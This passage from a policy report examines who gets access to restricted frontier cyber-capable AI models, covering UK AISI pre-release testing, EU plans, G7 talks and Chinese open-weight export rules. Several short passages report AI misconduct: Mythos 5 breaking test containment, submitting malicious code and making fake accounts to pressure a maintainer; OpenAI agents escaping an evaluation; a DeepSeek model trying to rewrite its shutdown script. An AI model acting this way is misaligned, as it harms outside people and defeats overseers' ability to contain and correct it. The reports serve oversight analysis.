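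ENISA joined the project as Anthropic was adding about 150 other organisations. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that by mid-June the company had given access to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including healthcare, communications, power and water providers. Giving these providers access may have mattered more for defence than admitting ENISA, because a water company can repair its own systems, while ENISA can advise governments and pass on warnings.

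The EU lost its access within days, when the US order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from the newest models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that when Washington partly restored access on 26 June, every approved organisation was American. Anthropic began arranging to restore foreign partners' access only after the controls ended. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described ENISA's access as restricted.

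The Commission had spent those weeks persuading Anthropic to grant access, but the US government could overrule the company. If an ally negotiates only with the developer, the developer may be unable to keep a promise of access.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

Representatives of several countries discussed a plan with the US government to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models during the summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, in Evian, France. They spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order three days earlier, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June. The Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post, relies on three unnamed diplomats, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies.

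That choice would have greatly affected who got access to the model and who decided. If the partners were countries, each government could decide which of its hospitals and utilities needed the model most. If they were companies, the United States or the developer would choose, and a multinational bank might qualify while a public water authority in the same city did not.

iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that the leaders had promised closer ties and worked on the scheme. No list of partners, criteria or starting date appears to have followed in public. If the leaders reached a private understanding, it did not put any allied organisation on the list Lutnick approved eight days later. The Commission's plan of 7 July sets out what the EU wants from the G7, including cooperation on standards and model evaluation, but does not mention the access scheme.

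NATO did no better when its leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc reported beforehand that the official programme would barely cover access to models, although European members were demanding it. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries, provided they moved first. But an ally can move first only if the country that controls the model grants it access.

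### What the EU promised in July

The Commission published its action plan on 7 July, a week after the United States lifted the controls. Three of the plan's commitments deal with testing and access.

| Commitment, in the Commission's words | Due | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| "support the establishment of an EU evaluation capacity for AI models" | 2027 | Independent European tests of models' abilities and safeguards, including for hacking |
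| "define a European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities" | Last quarter of 2026 | Criteria for deciding which European organisations should get a restricted model, and a process for admitting them |
| "develop a secure testing platform for AI with advanced cyber capabilities" | Last quarter of 2026 | A safe place for infrastructure operators and public authorities to try models on simulated systems |

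None of these commitments requires a developer to give anyone access to its models. The plan is a Commission communication, which announces policy but does not make law. The Commission describes the Blueprint as guidance that "will not introduce new obligations for providers". The testing platform would not supply models either. Participants would bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so an organisation that Anthropic had refused access to a model could not test that model on the platform.

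The Blueprint could still help by settling in advance questions that each developer now answers alone. It is supposed to set separate criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, along with security conditions that apply to all of them. It would also give developers a channel for telling European organisations early about planned access programmes. A company that wanted to admit 50 European defenders could then choose from candidates who met a known standard, instead of responding to whoever lobbied hardest.

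The Commission also wants the Blueprint to include contingency measures for access "restricted or withdrawn by a provider or a third-country authority". This clearly responds to the events of June, but the plan does not describe the measures. The EU could prepare substitutes and store the results of earlier scans, but its guidance cannot restore access to American servers. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states. A large joint contract would give the developer a commercial reason to keep serving Europe, but it would not restrain the US government.

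Bertuzzi mainly criticizes the plan for offering little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. The criticism is fair on access, but the evaluation capacity is more substantial, though late. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 within about five months of Mythos 5's release, so European testers who start in 2027 will be studying later models, and attackers may already have the capability that prompted the plan.

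The binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether those rules apply before a model reaches the market. If the rules do not apply until then, pre-release testing in the EU will depend on developers' consent, as it does in Britain.

### The dispute over British testing

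Britain had the kind of access to AI models that the EU wanted. Soon after the government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, leading developers began letting it test their models before release. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, assessing their abilities in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. But developers took part voluntarily, and the arrangement broke down in September 2026.

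On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

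On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, made the request. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) writes that a British official confirmed the report. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

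Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI.

The White House's request is probably why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents the request as the cause, but the press learned of it three weeks after the launch, and nobody has published its date. At the time, Anthropic gave no reason for withholding the model. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that the company had not linked its decision to an embarrassing AISI test in July, in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people outside the test.

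On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report, which had no immediate comment from the administration or the companies. Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither account mentions a written guarantee, so the White House could presumably make the same request about the next model.

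### What early testing is for

AISI needs more than a customer's account to measure what a model could do for an attacker, because testing only the public version mainly shows how often it refuses. For the July tests of Mythos 5, AISI had a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Such tests estimate what someone could do with a model after stealing its weights or bypassing its filters.

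The timing matters because a government that relied on AISI's April results for Mythos Preview would have underestimated the model by May, when AISI had results for a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

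If a developer gets test results before release, it can still strengthen a filter or postpone the launch, and the British government can warn banks and power companies while few people have the model. If the same results arrive six weeks after release, the developer can only affect how the model is used from then on, and the warning may come after the first attacks. Late testing still helps with later decisions, such as whether to extend a restricted model to more users. Mythos 5.1 was such a model, available only to vetted American organisations. The delay probably gave Britain less warning time without exposing it to immediate misuse, and nobody has shown that AISI would have found a danger that American testers missed.

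Other countries lose information too. AISI publishes many of its results and coordinates an international network of government institutes that develops shared methods for evaluating models. A smaller country with no testers of its own may know little about a restricted model beyond what the developer and AISI publish.

The two governments could have avoided most of the delay by testing at the same time. Under the June executive order, American officials may have a model for up to 30 days before release. If AISI has to wait while they test for 20 days, it gets 10. If both start on the first day, AISI gets all 30 and the Americans lose nothing. They could still ask AISI to keep its findings private until they had patched their own systems.

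### Who names the recipients

Developers, the US government and allied governments have all tried to influence which foreign defenders get access. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. It understands the model but may not know which company runs the pumps in a foreign city. In June, Lutnick approved a list, which gave him control over security but left out every ally. The Blueprint would give European authorities a say through published criteria.

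The ally's government could nominate organisations, since it knows which ones others depend on, and the developer could check whether each can keep an account secure. The developer's home country could object to a nominee within a fixed time, giving its reason to the ally's government even if it could not do so publicly. The weakness of this arrangement is that the nominating government might play favourites, for instance by putting its own spy agency ahead of its hospitals. Reserving a share of places for civilian infrastructure would limit this.

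### Whether access can end without notice

A developer has to suspend a stolen account at once, but can usually wait a few days before withdrawing access from a whole country. If access ends without notice, an ally's security team may lose the model halfway through a scan, with a flaw found but not yet fully repaired.

An organiser could separate the two by allowing immediate suspension of individual accounts but requiring, say, 14 days' notice before cutting off an ally's defenders as a group. In an emergency that affects the model itself, the developer could turn off the riskiest functions at once and leave code repair running. Such an agreement would help only if the developer's government accepted it, because an order like the one in June would override the developer's promises to its partners.

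Allies should prepare to lose access to American models. They can keep findings and unfinished repairs on their own systems, and practise with an open-weight model. The Commission already encourages European organisations to use open models to find flaws. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so a country that loses an American model may depend more on its rivals' models.

### Whether one country's tests count in another

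Governments can share test evidence and still reach different decisions. Britain might judge a model safe enough for general release based on the same results that lead Germany to limit it to vetted users. A pass or fail alone is much less useful to another government than a detailed record, which lets it apply its own threshold. That record would include which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they allowed and how much computing each attempt used.

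The EU could accept foreign evidence through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for developers to use qualified independent evaluators and to send any reports those evaluators produce to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission plans to propose criteria for who qualifies. If AISI met them, the AI Office could accept a British test without having a European team repeat it.

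Developers might give AISI less access or ask for narrower tests if its reports went straight to a regulator that can fine them. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred AISI to European evaluators because AISI has no regulatory power. The EU could reduce the problem by treating it as evidence of good practice when a developer fixes a fault found in an early test.

Accepting another country's results saves time but gives up a second chance to catch an error. If each team misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two teams that err independently both miss it only 4% of the time. Real teams share methods and will often miss the same things, so the gain is smaller. Countries could reasonably accept one good test for most models and retest only those that come close to a threshold. Britain and the United States can already work together this way, as they did on Kimi K3 in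 July. But that model was Chinese and on public sale, so neither government had an American secret to protect.

### How testers keep secrets

Joint testing involves several kinds of secrets, and each needs its own precautions. Foreign testers rarely need a copy of the weights, since the developer can host the model and give them an account. Testers should disclose unrepaired software flaws to the software's owner and as few others as possible. Governments also need to keep some test questions secret from developers. The Commission proposes shared confidentiality rules for its own platform and would have ENISA publish or pass on only combined results.

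The model can also cause harm during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s July tests in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm and has since improved its containment and monitoring.

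Every additional test site is another place where this could happen, so the incident is a good reason to inspect a site before sending it a model. But it gives little reason to trust only American sites, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month had also escaped from an evaluation that OpenAI itself ran.

### How wide to make the circle

One argument for sharing a model with only a few allies is that governments need time to repair their own systems. Bertuzzi reports that American security agencies said in June that Mythos had needed only a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government computers. A government that learns this has good reason to want the flaws repaired before more people have the model. More recipients also mean more accounts to steal and more staff whom a hostile state could bribe.

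Washington may have another, unstated motive for delaying sharing. Stanciuc writes that US agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. When an ally finds and repairs a flaw, American spies can no longer use it. This would be an understandable reason for an intelligence agency to delay, but it would leave allies with unrepaired flaws.

Chatham House argues for giving more allies access. It says that shutting out allies and their safety institutes does not make the United States readier for a global crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need to respond. For example, an attack that stops payments at a large European bank would quickly affect American banks. Chatham House also doubts that tight restrictions can fully prevent a valuable technology from spreading. If they can't, they mostly affect how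 well prepared allies are when it spreads.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different recipients. Unpatched American computers are a reason to delay giving the model to thousands of foreign users, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few dozen AISI staff who run it on simulated networks. The added risk of theft is also small if many companies already have access. At the illustrative breach rate of 2% per organisation per year used earlier, a programme with 200 organisations would have 4 breaches a year on average. Adding five equally secure allied testing institutes would raise that to 4.1.

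Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, as saying that AI companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, denying AISI access does little to protect the weights, which stay with the developer either way.

An organiser could therefore admit allied and American testers at the same time. Allied national cyber agencies and operators of essential services could follow perhaps two weeks later, giving Americans a head start on urgent repairs. On the assumptions used above, this delay would lower the allies' chance of finishing in time by only a few percentage points. Smaller organisations could use products that run the model in the background and return a patch, so they would have no account to lose.

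Sharing access only with allies would still leave most countries out. Chatham House warns that a trusted-partners scheme limited to certain countries will increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without. Excluded countries run the same software as members but have less reason to help keep the capability from spreading.

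## Dealing with developers and states outside the arrangement

Even if several countries agree to keep dangerous models on guarded servers, a company outside the agreement may publish an equally capable model. Members can do a good deal about this before the weights are public, but much less afterwards. China is the main case because the strongest open-weight models come from there.

### Why Beijing allows open releases

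China's president, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then immediately called for risk awareness and controllability. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

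Publishing model weights partly makes up for a shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. A company that publishes its weights lets developers elsewhere improve the model and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it. It also needs fewer chips to serve customers while it trains the next model. American chip controls therefore slow Chinese training but also give Chinese companies a reason to publish the models they do train.

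Publishing model weights also helps these companies win foreign users. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer that Americans will not accept a Chinese company's API, so the company has to be open to enter the market. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US order of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, and Lawfare noted that the company marketed it on the promise of access without borders. The Chinese state benefits too, because ministries, banks and the army that hold the weights can run a model offline, where no supplier can switch it off.

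A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to threaten the country with such a model, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has better models. This offers limited reassurance, because attackers can rent computing power, and a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost only about $42 in the British tests.

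Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, since Chinese internet users are already closely identified and watched. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen, might change it. Officials may also expect American companies to run into any new danger about six months before Chinese companies do, which would leave time to block the next Chinese release. That works only if the danger becomes apparent within those months and nobody has already published a model that poses it.

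### What China has decided

Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must submit it to the country's internet regulator and show that it meets strict content rules, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Those rules govern what a model may tell people in China and do not test whether it would help a foreign criminal.

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access. Two scholars have also proposed controls, though neither proposal is law. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier system in May at a meeting convened by a division of China's highest court, and it attracted attention around the time of the July report. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic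 open-source technology, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security review. Developers would in principle not publish technology that is central to national security, or would open it only within a tightly controlled group. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people work out how to make biological or chemical weapons.

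China's government took its first formal step on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the plan in an interview carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Only a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the ministries adopt the final list, companies must register before they export any of these technologies, and they judge for themselves whether theirs is covered.

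| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Content review before a public launch in China | In force | Does not address dangerous capabilities abroad |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October | Companies must report covered exports |
| Longer list of banned and restricted exports | Draft, with comments closed on 15 November | Would give most open-sourcing an automatic licence |
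| Three-tier scheme | A scholar's proposal | Would keep the most sensitive models unpublished |
| Other limits on foreign access | Reported talks | Unknown |

The draft restricts publication much less than its subject suggests. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted AI technology would get a licence almost as soon as it applied, and technology that is already public would not be controlled. Use through an API or app would not count as an export, which is the opposite of the position the US Commerce Department took against Anthropic. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to publish a model worldwide than to install it for one foreign bank. This suits a policy of spreading Chinese technology but does little to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals.

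The strictest provisions could still affect some models. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws. A capable general-purpose model can do both, and the ministry's explanation does not make clear whether such a model would fall into either category. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

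So far, registration does not seem to have held back many model releases. In October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to open-source their models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights the following month.

### Restraint by Chinese companies

Some Chinese developers have begun to set their own limits. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and leading closed ones.

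A test published about a week earlier illustrates why the two approvals should be separate. Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Anyone running a downloaded copy can turn the filters off. But DeepSeek's policy, like Google's, compares a candidate model with what is already available, and it has the same weakness, because each company can point to the previous company's release.

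MiniMax's M4 model broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known weakness and found a way to attack the company's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

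This resembles an American trusted-access programme, except that foreign defenders cannot apply. MiniMax's restrictions also need checking, because Moonshot had made a similar claim and K3.1 Pro then refused none of the tasks in the British tests. If the restrictions come from training and users hold the weights, fine-tuning may restore some of the missing abilities.

### Where outside governments can intervene

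Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The other tools also have to be applied at the right chokepoints to work.

| Tool | When it works best | What it cannot reach once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Before training | People who already own enough chips, or rent them where the controls do not apply |
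| Controls on publishing weights | Between training and release | Every existing copy |
| Rules for cloud hosts | While most users have to rent computing power | Private machines, and hosts in other countries |
| Rules for model repositories | In the first hours after an upload | Downloaded copies and file-sharing networks |
| Safety tests as a condition of sale | Before release, if the developer wants the market | Anyone who does not need permission to use the model |
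| Bans on foreign models | Before lawful users come to depend on them | Criminals, and users in countries without a ban |
| Faster defence | Before and after release | Harm that no repair can prevent, and systems that nobody updates |

Of these tools, only **chip controls** let an outside government slow a developer that wants nothing from it except hardware. Cheung and Wang report that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of them. The controls can therefore lengthen the time between Chinese models. A similar assessment in Just Security in August held that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chip controls are much less useful after a model is released, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

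**Controls on publication** depend on the developer's own government. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights if it chose to. The US government cannot do this for a model trained in China. Its short-lived rule on exporting weights would not have helped because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The exclusion was sensible, since a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would mostly burden the people who obey it. An older Just Security article also called such controls porous and likely to be ineffective.

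**Cloud hosts** are a more promising place to intervene, at least for models as large as Kimi K3, which most people will use through a company's servers. A government could require every host in its territory to check the identity of customers who use such a model, filter their requests and keep records. That would restore much of the control that Moonshot gave up when it published the weights. In 2024 the US government proposed a narrower rule, which never took effect, that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

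Customers can avoid a rule for hosts by moving to a host in a country without it. Criminal groups can also avoid it by buying hardware and running smaller models themselves. This second gap will probably widen as developers make smaller models more capable.

Repositories such as Hugging Face could hold back a new model until someone has tested it, or remove it after a bad result. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month, a site that took a week to remove a model would have served about 700,000 downloads, and any one of those users could keep it available by uploading it elsewhere. Holding a very capable model for a few days before the first download would achieve more than removing it later, though a developer in a hurry could post the file on its own website.

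### Safety tests as a condition of sale

A proposal in Just Security would have the United States admit any model, Chinese or American, that passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. If later tests found a flaw, the regulator could withdraw the model from the market. According to the article, China could hardly object in principle, because it screens American models before it lets them in. The Kimi K3 test in July showed that government testers can assess a Chinese model without the developer's help.

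This approach is appealing because it gives an outside developer a reason to be careful before it publishes. In the earlier example, a company gained $8 million from a harmful release because others bore nearly all the harm. If failing a test would cost the company more than $8 million in sales, it would do better to hold the weights back or make the model safer. Open-weight developers do have sales to lose. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of revenue when other companies host their models, and a host in a member country would stop paying if it could no longer offer the model.

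The European Union already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer whose model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

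For a start-up with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, and the Commission may struggle to collect even that from a company with no offices or assets in Europe. Its power to withdraw a model from the European market is probably the stronger threat. European companies would then have to stop offering the model, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it, and a ransomware group outside Europe could keep using it.

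Regulators would also need to test what an open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and not just how often it refuses. A hosted model with the same abilities could reasonably pass, because its developer can keep its safeguards in place. Even a rule that ignored nationality would therefore fall hardest on open-weight models, which for now means mostly on Chinese companies. Beijing would probably call this protectionism. The best response would be to apply the same test to American open-weight models and publish the results.

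### Whether to ban Chinese models

In July, American officials considered blunter measures. Just Security lists an emergency order against transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, disclosure requirements and warnings from regulators. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports of chips and other American technology to the companies on it. Listing a company would not stop Americans from downloading its models.

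Supporters of limits make three different arguments. One is that free Chinese models make their users dependent. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares these models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world. The developer gives away the weights, sells services around them and ends up with customers who cannot easily leave. Some Chinese scholars hope for something similar. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms.

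Another argument is about security. Saxe warns about Chinese models that run commands on American servers. This is a good reason to keep these models out of military networks and power stations until someone has examined them closely, but a weaker reason to stop a university from using one on an isolated computer. Sending data to a Chinese company's API carries a further risk that running the weights locally does not, so a sensible rule would treat the two separately.

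Officials pressed hardest on theft, accusing Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had much influence. Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies. Just Security recommends sending such complaints to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can exclude infringing goods after hearing evidence. This procedure seems right, but a case could take far longer than a model stays current, and an exclusion order cannot recall copies of a model that have already been downloaded.

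The first argument against an American ban is that it would stop companies and researchers, some of whom are defenders, from using K3 but would not stop criminals. Under a general ban, an American company that needed GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did in July, would have to break the law or find another model during an emergency.

American industry mostly opposed restrictions. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Many of them build products on cheap open models, so they had a financial interest in the outcome but are also well placed to judge what a ban would cost.

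A ban would also have a limited effect abroad. Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Rio de Janeiro's city government has done the same. If only the United States banned these models, the rest of the world would keep using them, and American companies would know less about software that both their foreign customers and attackers run.

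A ban on Chinese models in sensitive government systems is therefore easy to defend. A general ban would do almost nothing to slow the spread of a dangerous capability. It might protect American developers from competition and reduce dependence on China, and some people will think those are good enough reasons for it.

### Preparing for a release nobody can stop

When the other tools fail, members can still try to repair their systems before attackers learn to use the new model. A member government has much more influence over how quickly defenders work than over when a developer in Beijing releases a model. Suppose both sides get the weights on the same day, and attackers need three months on average to put them to use. If defenders need an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection, as in Commey's illustration, and each side has a constant daily chance of finishing, the defenders have a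 38% chance of finishing first. Halving their average time raises that chance to 56%.

Some of the work can begin before the weights are released. The British and American institutes tested K3 while it was still only on Moonshot's servers. If such a test finds dangerous capabilities, governments could immediately warn operators of essential services and start using the hosted model to scan the most widely used software for vulnerabilities. Once the weights are published, defenders whom American companies have turned away can use them too. A Belgian hospital, for example, could run K3 without anyone's permission, although it would probably need outside chips and staff.

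Faster repair mainly helps against hacking. Against a model that could guide an unskilled person through making a pathogen, members would need vaccines and disease surveillance, which take years to build up. For biological threats, members therefore have to rely much more on persuading the developer or its government before the model is published.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials talked about AI several times in 2026 but have published very little. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails in Beijing in May, but nothing was signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), written before their next meeting. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted the two governments' September dialogue on AI with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails.

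The September talks produced the most concrete result so far. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

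The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving one of its own models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week earlier, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had described the talks as "still a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

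On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a list of them. The one specific point to emerge is that both leaders want people involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), who reported this in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side has explained how it would work. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the summit.

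Nothing made public so far commits either country to restricting the release of weights, testing models before publication or checking who uses them. The incident channel could help if a model escaped from a test or attacked a foreign network, since a quick explanation might keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. It would help less with a published model, because the weights would already be widely copied by the time the model caused an incident.

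The channel would do more to limit proliferation if the two governments also used it before a release. If American testers found that a hosted Chinese model could break into power grids, they could tell Beijing while the developer still held the only copy of the weights. Chinese officials would have their own reasons to listen, since attackers could also use the published model against Chinese grids.

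## Drafting an international arrangement

No published agreement between states yet settles who may use a dangerous model or when a developer may release one. The closest is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The signatories included Britain, France, Japan and Canada, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The developers acknowledged that people can remove safeguards, but did not promise to withhold any model.

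An arrangement on access would need firmer promises. Members would have to restrict the same models, warn each other before a release, and give each other's defenders access in return. Governments have tried shared restrictions on hacking tools, and they have accepted limits in exchange for access to nuclear technology.

### How a control on spyware caught security researchers

The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then license exports of those goods under their own laws. In December 2013, the 41 member states added tools for using "intrusion software" to the lists. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that Britain and France negotiated the addition after the Arab Spring because Western companies had sold repressive governments software for spying on dissidents.

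The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They wanted to cover the spying toolkits that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies. But a researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is real also writes code that defeats a protection and makes a program follow outside instructions, so the control also covered the knowledge needed to write an ordinary demonstration.

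Officials who helped draft the control told the campaign group Privacy International that they never intended this. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* traces the risk to the standard Wassenaar practice of controlling both an item and the technology for making it.

The United States proposed its version in May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau confirmed that this would cover unpublished research on software flaws and products for testing network security. Published research was exempt, so someone who found a flaw in a German company's product could post the details online for anyone, including criminals, but might need a licence to send them privately to the company.

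The bureau dropped the proposal after receiving almost 300 comments. In 2016, American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to narrow the control, but they succeeded in December 2017. The amended text covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a description that fits attackers' tools better than researchers' tools. It exempts technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, as well as basic software updates.

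The United States applied the amended control only in January 2022, through the Federal Register rule *Information Security Controls* (2021). Exporters may now send these tools to most countries without applying for a licence, unless they have reason to know that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission.

The whole process took eight years. The EU had listed intrusion software since 2015, so European and American companies worked under different rules for much of that time. AISI has found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. At that rate, they would catch up more than a dozen times in eight years.

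Parts of this approach would suit AI models. National licensing lets a government join without giving an international body power over its companies. The American rule also depends on what people do with a tool and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a vetting programme tries to establish both.

Other parts would not carry over. Some components of an attacker's toolkit exist only to run an attack, whereas a general-purpose model finds a flaw the same way whether the user wants to repair or exploit it. An exemption for published material would exclude open-weight models from the control. Wassenaar members also change their lists only by consensus, at a meeting each December. If each of 41 members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a change, all of them would accept it only 12% of the time. A German Marshall Fund commentary calls such regimes structurally incapable of keeping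 up with AI, and the history of this control supports that view.

### Restraint in return for access

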